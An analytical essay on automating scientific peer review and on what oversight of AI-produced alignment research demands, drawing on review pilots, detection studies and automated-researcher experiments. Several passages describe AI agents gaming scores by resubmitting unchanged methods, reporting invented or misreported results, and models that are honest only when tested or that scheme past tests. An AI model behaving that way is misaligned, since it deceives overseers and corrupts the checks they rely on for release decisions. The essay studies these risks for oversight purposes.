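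The AI and human reviews also had different mixes of judges, with authors giving 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated both kinds of review 0.2 on average and committee members rated both 0.8, the AI reviews would appear to be ahead by 0.22 even though neither group preferred them. The different mixes cannot explain the whole preference for AI reviews, because it was stronger among authors than among committee members, but they make the overall differences unreliable measures of how strong the preference was. Authors also chose whether to respond, and they sent only 575 responses about AI reviews, so at most one AI review in forty got a response from an author.

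In the 320 usable written comments, the most frequent complaint about the pilot was that the AI judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Yet the AI reviews apparently did slightly better than human ones on the questionnaire item about whether a review conveyed the paper's significance and impact accurately. Both results could hold if human reviewers often say little about significance, and the people who chose to comment had seen the AI get it wrong. Some of the weakness came from the system's instructions to ignore preprints when looking for related work, since a preprint can show that an idea is not new.

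Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference, so the system has detection rates as well as ratings. It found 76% of the errors in correctness, 75% in evaluations, 67% in the story, 57% in presentation and 45% in significance. The planted errors may differ in difficulty, but the order agrees with the respondents' praise for technical checks and their complaints about significance. The significance stage had found 53% of the significance errors, so the system left some of them out when it compiled the final review.

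Of the committee members who rated an AI review, 46.6% agreed that it raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper.

### Feedback before submission

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives its reviews to authors before they submit, and the authors decide what to do with them. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that the tool divides a paper into segments, gives the harder ones more computing time, and combines the findings into one report. Google offered it to authors at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and then at ICML 2026. NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR later adopted it.

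In a survey of 733 ICML authors who used an AI paper assistant, 35.4% of those whose papers contained theory said it had found substantive gaps in that theory, and 31% of those whose papers contained experiments said they had run new ones because of it. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives the same percentages but for 869 responses. A gap counted as substantive if it took more than an hour to fix. These answers are better evidence than a general rating, because authors know their own proofs well and had to act on the problem. However, the 31% doesn't show that the new experiments were needed, since authors may run experiments just in case a reviewer asks for them.

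At STOC, only 11.6% of 124 respondents reported substantive gaps in theory. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the share was higher at ICML because ICML papers are less rigorous and so contain more gaps to find. The lower STOC figure does not show that the tool was worse at checking proofs.

The tool processed about 4,500 papers at ICML, so the 869 responses represent at most 19% of them. If authors who got nothing useful ignored the survey, and theory authors responded at the same rate as others, the true share of theory papers with a substantive gap could be as low as 7%. The first published STOC figures, in Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, also exclude respondents who did not agree to have their feedback published. Of those who agreed, 97% found the tool helpful.

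The survey also shows how far helpfulness can diverge from correctness. At STOC, 92.7% of respondents called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% called it mostly or entirely grounded in fact. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% found the feedback helpful without considering most of it grounded. The corresponding minimum at ICML is 26% using the paper's figures, but the retrospective reports that 73.3% of ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, not 90.7%, which would lower the minimum to about 8%. The two ratings are consistent because finding a single fatal bug is worthwhile even if the feedback also includes a page of mistaken objections, provided that the reader can recognise the mistakes.

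Jayaram and colleagues also tested a later version of the tool on 29 errors in equations and proofs, taken from the mathematics and computer-science papers in SPOT. The tool found 89.7% of them, while a single pass by its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55.2%. One of the researchers checked every grade. The scores can't be compared directly with o3's in SPOT because the grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The tool also searches the web, so it could have found the notices that disclosed the errors. Even so, the 55.2% suggests that models have become much better at finding natural errors in proofs. The test did not measure precision, though false claims that a proof was wrong were among the three problems that authors in the pilots reported most often.

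## Which review skills matter for overseeing AI-produced alignment research

Alignment researchers try to train AI systems to act as people intend, and they test whether a particular system does. Reviewing their work takes the same seven skills as reviewing other research, but a developer may use the results to decide whether to release a model. The errors that matter most are therefore the ones that would change that decision. A wrong total in a table may not affect the decision, but a flawed measure of honesty could mean nobody knows whether the model is honest.

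### Three results and the errors that matter most

Suppose AI systems produce an experiment, a theorem and a conceptual argument for a company that is about to release a model. (All three are invented.)

The experiment tests a training method meant to make models less deceptive. In each of 100 conversations, a user presses the model to lie. Before training, the model lies in 40 conversations and tells the truth in 60. Afterwards it lies in only 10, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the method cuts deception by three-quarters. But the trained model tells the truth in only 20 conversations and refuses to answer in the other 70. When it does answer, it still lies a third of the time, compared with 40% before, so the training mostly taught it to avoid the question.

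A reviewer could look up every citation, recompute the three-quarters figure and run the code without finding anything wrong. To catch the error, she has to ask whether the number of lies per 100 conversations is a good measure of deception, which is a question about method. The refusals are at least in the data, but if the model had instead learned to recognise the test and to be honest only when tested, every figure would look right, and she would have to think of a different test to expose the problem.

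Checking code can sometimes expose a flawed measure too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine a research agent that tests whether a model is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The agent names a file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test sees the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

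Suppose a company relies on a theorem about its training scheme. The theorem guarantees that a model trained under the scheme will give false answers to at most 1% of the questions it receives after release, provided that these resemble the training questions. Lean has checked every step of the proof. Suppose also that the model answers a million questions, including 100 where a false answer could cause serious harm. The theorem allows 10,000 false answers, so it would still hold if the model lied in response to all 100. A false step in the proof would leave the company with no guarantee, but a program can check the steps. A person still has to compare the theorem's assumptions and conclusion with what the company needs to know.

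The conceptual argument is that people can trust a series of models if they check the first one thoroughly and each model then checks the next. Each model is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so the predecessor can judge it. This argument assumes that a small gain in capability brings only a small gain in the ability to hide a fault. It also leaves out the possibility that one mistaken approval would undermine every later check. A reviewer can't find these gaps by running or calculating anything. She has to think of something the text doesn't mention, as she would to notice a missing control in an experiment or an unstated assumption in a proof.

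Checking citations or numbers would not catch the decisive error in any of these examples. Numerical errors can also be decisive, since a misplaced decimal point in the rate of harmful behaviour could lead a company to release a dangerous model. But a second person can settle a dispute about a decimal point in minutes, while competent researchers may disagree for years about whether a test measures honesty.

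Novelty matters less here than at a conference, because a company can benefit as much from an old method that reduces deception as from a new one. Significance here means how much a result should change the company's decision, and citation counts do little to help a reviewer judge that.

### Leike and Wentworth on delegating the research

Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating research is easier than producing it, so people could delegate most of the research to AI systems and spend their own time judging the results. One of his examples is the NeurIPS conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. Even so, the two committees in the conference's 2021 experiment agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for papers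 rated highly enough for a talk or special mention.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because committees choosing at random would also agree on most papers. If the 94% covers all submissions, chance could explain all of it, since two committees that each picked 3% at random for the top rating would agree about 94% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, because both could have made the same mistake.

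He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else. The difficulty would then affect human research as much as AI research. This is a good reason to think that people will need to evaluate alignment research whoever does it, but it is not a reason to think they will be able to.

Leike also qualifies the claim, saying that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate, and that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He adds that progress in conceptual alignment work is hard to recognise because researchers largely disagree about what counts as progress. He nevertheless says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation for academic research, including alignment research.

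John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people who delegate the research will be like clients who hire an expert without understanding the job. He imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds that it isn't trying to deceive anyone and is only predicting what text would normally follow such a question. Their manager concludes that they can trust the answer. The inspection was correct, but a prediction of likely text may have nothing to do with whether the plan is good. The manager makes the same kind of mistake as a reviewer who accepts the count of lies in the invented experiment.

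Wentworth thinks this ignorance, rather than the quality of the AI, will be the main obstacle. People who don't notice a failure can't correct it by trial and error. He proposes that the people who delegate learn more about alignment, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. In a review below the post, a reader replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so cautious people could still gain something from delegation.

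How much they would gain depends on the size of that difference. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises the concerns of Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic of delegation, and suggests that the advantage of grading over writing might be small. Its example is a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over AI "takeoff speeds", meaning how fast AI capabilities would accelerate. Both made reasonable points, and people following the debate in 2021 were confused about who was right.

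### Empirical and conceptual work

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" research by whether a clear measure improved, and "normal science", in which Carlsmith includes mathematics, by whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. People can't rely on experiments or formal methods to evaluate conceptual research, so they have to think it through. Carlsmith notes that people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields, which include philosophy and forecasting the long-term future.

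Carlsmith thinks much alignment research looks like normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He hopes AI systems could then do a large amount of empirical work on better ways to evaluate conceptual alignment research. On this view, reviewers first need to be able to check methods and proofs, because results that pass those checks could help people build the tools for judging arguments.

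By his division, the invented experiment and theorem are normal science, and the argument for the release plan is conceptual. But the experiment also requires a conceptual judgment about whether a refusal counts as honesty, and the theorem requires one about whether a limit of 1% is good enough when the harmful questions are rare.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise this objection to plans to automate alignment research. They focus on tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a test result reveals about a model's behaviour after release. They expect people to make most of these judgments in the early stages of automation. Later, AI systems would choose the measures themselves, and a flaw in a measure would affect all the work that relied on it.

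Researchers in other sciences face hard judgments too, but they often discover their mistakes when a later experiment fails. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a company that wrongly thinks a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay makes a related point, that researchers can eventually judge work on making AI more capable by measures such as revenue, but must rely on possibly faulty human judgment to assess alignment.

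Bowkis and colleagues offer arguments but don't estimate how often such errors would go undetected. Many faults in alignment research also show up in small models, where researchers can safely repeat a test as often as they like. The argument is strongest for dangers that appear only in more capable models, because no one can check in advance whether results from weaker models carry over.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

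In August 2026, Anthropic researchers and a colleague reported an experiment in which AI systems did well at a measurable kind of alignment research (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open-weight models. The faults included deception, following harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each one for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and received scores from a separate program.

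For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 would therefore score 0.5. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall, so exploiting a flaw in one benchmark was not enough. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

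Chen and colleagues checked the results in several ways.

| Check | Error it could expose |
|---|---|
| An AI monitor compared each method's description with its code | The agent did something other than what it described |
| A benchmark that the agents never saw | The improvement was limited to the benchmarks they optimised |
| Simulated conversations of one, three and five turns | The improvement was limited to fixed test questions |
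| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | The method worked only on small models |
| Tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions | The method made the model less capable |

The agents' highest-scoring methods beat the untrained models on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on the larger models and reduced the faults in almost all the simulated conversations. The conversations are the strongest of these tests because Chen and colleagues had not used them to choose the methods.

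The AI monitor did part of a reviewer's work on code, and covered more methods than people could have inspected by rerunning them. But people had already made the hardest judgment about method when they chose and validated the benchmarks. A method that taught a model to dodge awkward questions, as in the invented experiment, could pass the ability tests if the model still solved mathematics problems. When the agents worked on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested, and someone had to think of both dangers before the agents could avoid them.

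The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The result is stronger evidence that AI systems can supply many promising methods than that their ideas are better than people's.

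Chen and colleagues also tested whether novelty helped by telling some agents to pursue only methods that an AI judge considered new. In the simulated conversations, the resulting method reduced power-seeking much more than the usual one did, but reduced sycophancy less. These two comparisons are only weak evidence, but they fit the view that a company has little reason to care whether a safe training method is original.

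In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The retrained version scored 65% on alignment in simulated conversations, and the version that Anthropic released scored 72%. This trial is closer to the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where one model helps to make a stronger one safe. It is also more vulnerable to a flawed measure than the main experiment, because the agent was optimising its score on the same kind of conversation used for the final scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests are stand-ins for behaviour after release, and that they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

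### Two papers that the original researchers rejected

The same model did badly when nobody gave it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One submission was on a topic close to alignment: the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

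They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and a single script could reproduce all the results. But the agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped the most promising ideas too soon. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways.

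The agents' AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished PDF, found many of the flaws that the experts later raised. The expert on personas called one measure weak and possibly circular. The AI reviewer had asked how a fixed list of words could measure how long-winded a text was rather than what it was about. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Both the human expert and the AI reviewer objected to this conclusion. So for these two papers, an AI reviewer did ask whether a measure tracked the intended property and whether the conclusion followed.

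The AI reviews listed each paper's fatal flaws among many minor ones without prioritizing them, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents then added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. A list like this is useful for a safety decision only if someone can pick out the criticism that invalidates the result. Bianchi and colleagues' checker was fairly good at separating serious mistakes from trivial ones, but it looked only for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas.

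The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues make this point themselves. To test whether the reviewer could recognise good research, they would also have needed to give it the two original papers or others of similar quality.

Two papers are a small sample. The experts also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results fits Carlsmith's division. Opus 4.8 succeeded when people had already turned the question into scores and failed when it had to decide what would count as an answer. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this was the only cause.

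### How much review time automation saves

Automating some review skills, even reliably, saves only the time that people spend on them. Suppose, using made-up figures, that reviewing an alignment paper takes 20 hours, including 2 on citations, 2 on numbers and 4 on code. If an AI system takes over all 8 of those hours, 12 remain, and the same people can review 20/12, or about 1.67, times as many papers. Making the automated checks faster or cheaper would not raise this figure, because people would still spend 12 hours on the rest of each review.

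The gain would be smaller if people had to follow up on the system's flags. With two hours of follow-up per paper, each review would take reviewers 14 hours instead of 20, so they could handle about 1.43 times as many papers. To review ten times as many, they could spend only two hours on each, so AI would have to take over 18 of the 20 hours, including most of the work on method and on deciding how much a result matters.

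A team with 600 hours a month could go from reading 30 papers to 50. If AI systems wrote 300 papers a month, the team would still read only one in six, and someone would have to choose which ones. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI system pick a few key papers for people to study, but point out that people would then have to trust its judgment of what is important. Judging significance well therefore matters more when reviewers are scarce.

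The team could also keep reviewing 30 papers and spend the 8 hours saved per paper on the harder questions, which would then get 20 hours instead of 12. This may be the better use of the time if a company needs to be sure of a few results before a release.

### When the author and the reviewer are both AI systems

Most measured detection rates are for honest human mistakes or planted errors. They may not apply when an AI system writes the paper and a similar system reviews it.

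Suppose a model makes 100 errors while drafting a set of papers. On a second look it can recognise 80 of them but not the other 20, perhaps because it misunderstands how a certain test works. In an experiment with the same mix of planted errors, it would detect 80%. But if it corrects its own drafts before submitting them, only the 20 errors it can't recognise remain, and a copy of the model reviewing the finished papers will find none of them. A reviewer with the same overall skill but unrelated blind spots would find 16.

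Real cases will fall between these extremes. Models miss some errors only by chance, so a second review should help. A model from another company should also help, because the systems Litvak tested often missed different errors. But all of those systems missed the same seven errors, and Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers overlapped with one another much more than the human reviewers did. People wrote the papers in all these studies, so the results don't show how much a second company's model would add when AI is the author.

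Shared assumptions can also make a body of research look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming, all based on one theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper's test would miss a scheming model 30% of the time if the theory is right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten would miss it is then 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and every test would miss a scheming model in that case, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 10%. Each paper could be free of errors, so reviewing them one at a time would not expose the problem.

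Review also becomes less reliable when work is optimised to pass it. Suppose a reviewer accepts 5% of flawed papers. If an AI system keeps revising a flawed paper, and each version has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). This can happen without any intent to mislead if the system keeps the changes that improve its reviews. Training can have the same effect if the reward is based on the reviewer's verdict, because it reinforces whatever the reviewer accepts, including errors the reviewer can't see. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect the remaining errors to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

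Chen and colleagues saw a mild version of this. They found rule-breaking in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by luck. A final test that plays no part in choosing or revising the work protects against such luck, as the simulated conversations did in their main experiment, but not against a blind spot that the people or models who designed the test also have.

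### Whether partial automation helps or misleads

There is a good case for using the more mechanical skills as soon as they are reliable. A result from the wrong script is worthless even if the experiment is well designed, and few reviewers have time to read the code. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the lead agent on each project had instructions to double-check the work it delegated to other agents. These lead agents caught all five invented or misreported results that the researchers found. Mechanical checks also make human judgment easier, because confirming a specific fault takes less skill than finding it.

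The main danger is that people will take a clean report on citations, numbers and code as a sign that the whole paper is sound. With human authors, that inference has some merit, because researchers who are careless about one thing tend to be careless about others. Suppose 20% of papers use a flawed measure, and 60% of those also contain a wrong number, compared with 20% of the other papers. Among papers with no wrong numbers, only about 11% would then have a flawed measure, so a clean report on the numbers nearly halves the risk.

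The connection between correct numbers and a good measure may not hold for AI-written papers. If their numbers are almost always right, whether or not the measure is any good, a clean report leaves the risk of a bad measure at about 20%. The two rejected papers had reproducible results but poor designs, so a clean report would have been a bad guide to their quality. A company that learned to trust clean reports on human papers could therefore become overconfident about AI papers, even if the checker made no mistakes.

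The agents gave too much weight to a favourable verdict. One outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the other tools and the agents' own reviewer were much more critical. Both agents cited the favourable verdict as important context in their final reports. Human reviewers may be more sceptical, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the volume of AI research to pressure reviewers to work quickly.

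The danger is smaller when a checker also lists what it did not examine. For the invented experiment, it could report that the figures match the code and that nobody has yet assessed whether the number of lies is a good measure of deception. The company would then know which question to give its best reviewers before deciding whether to release the model.
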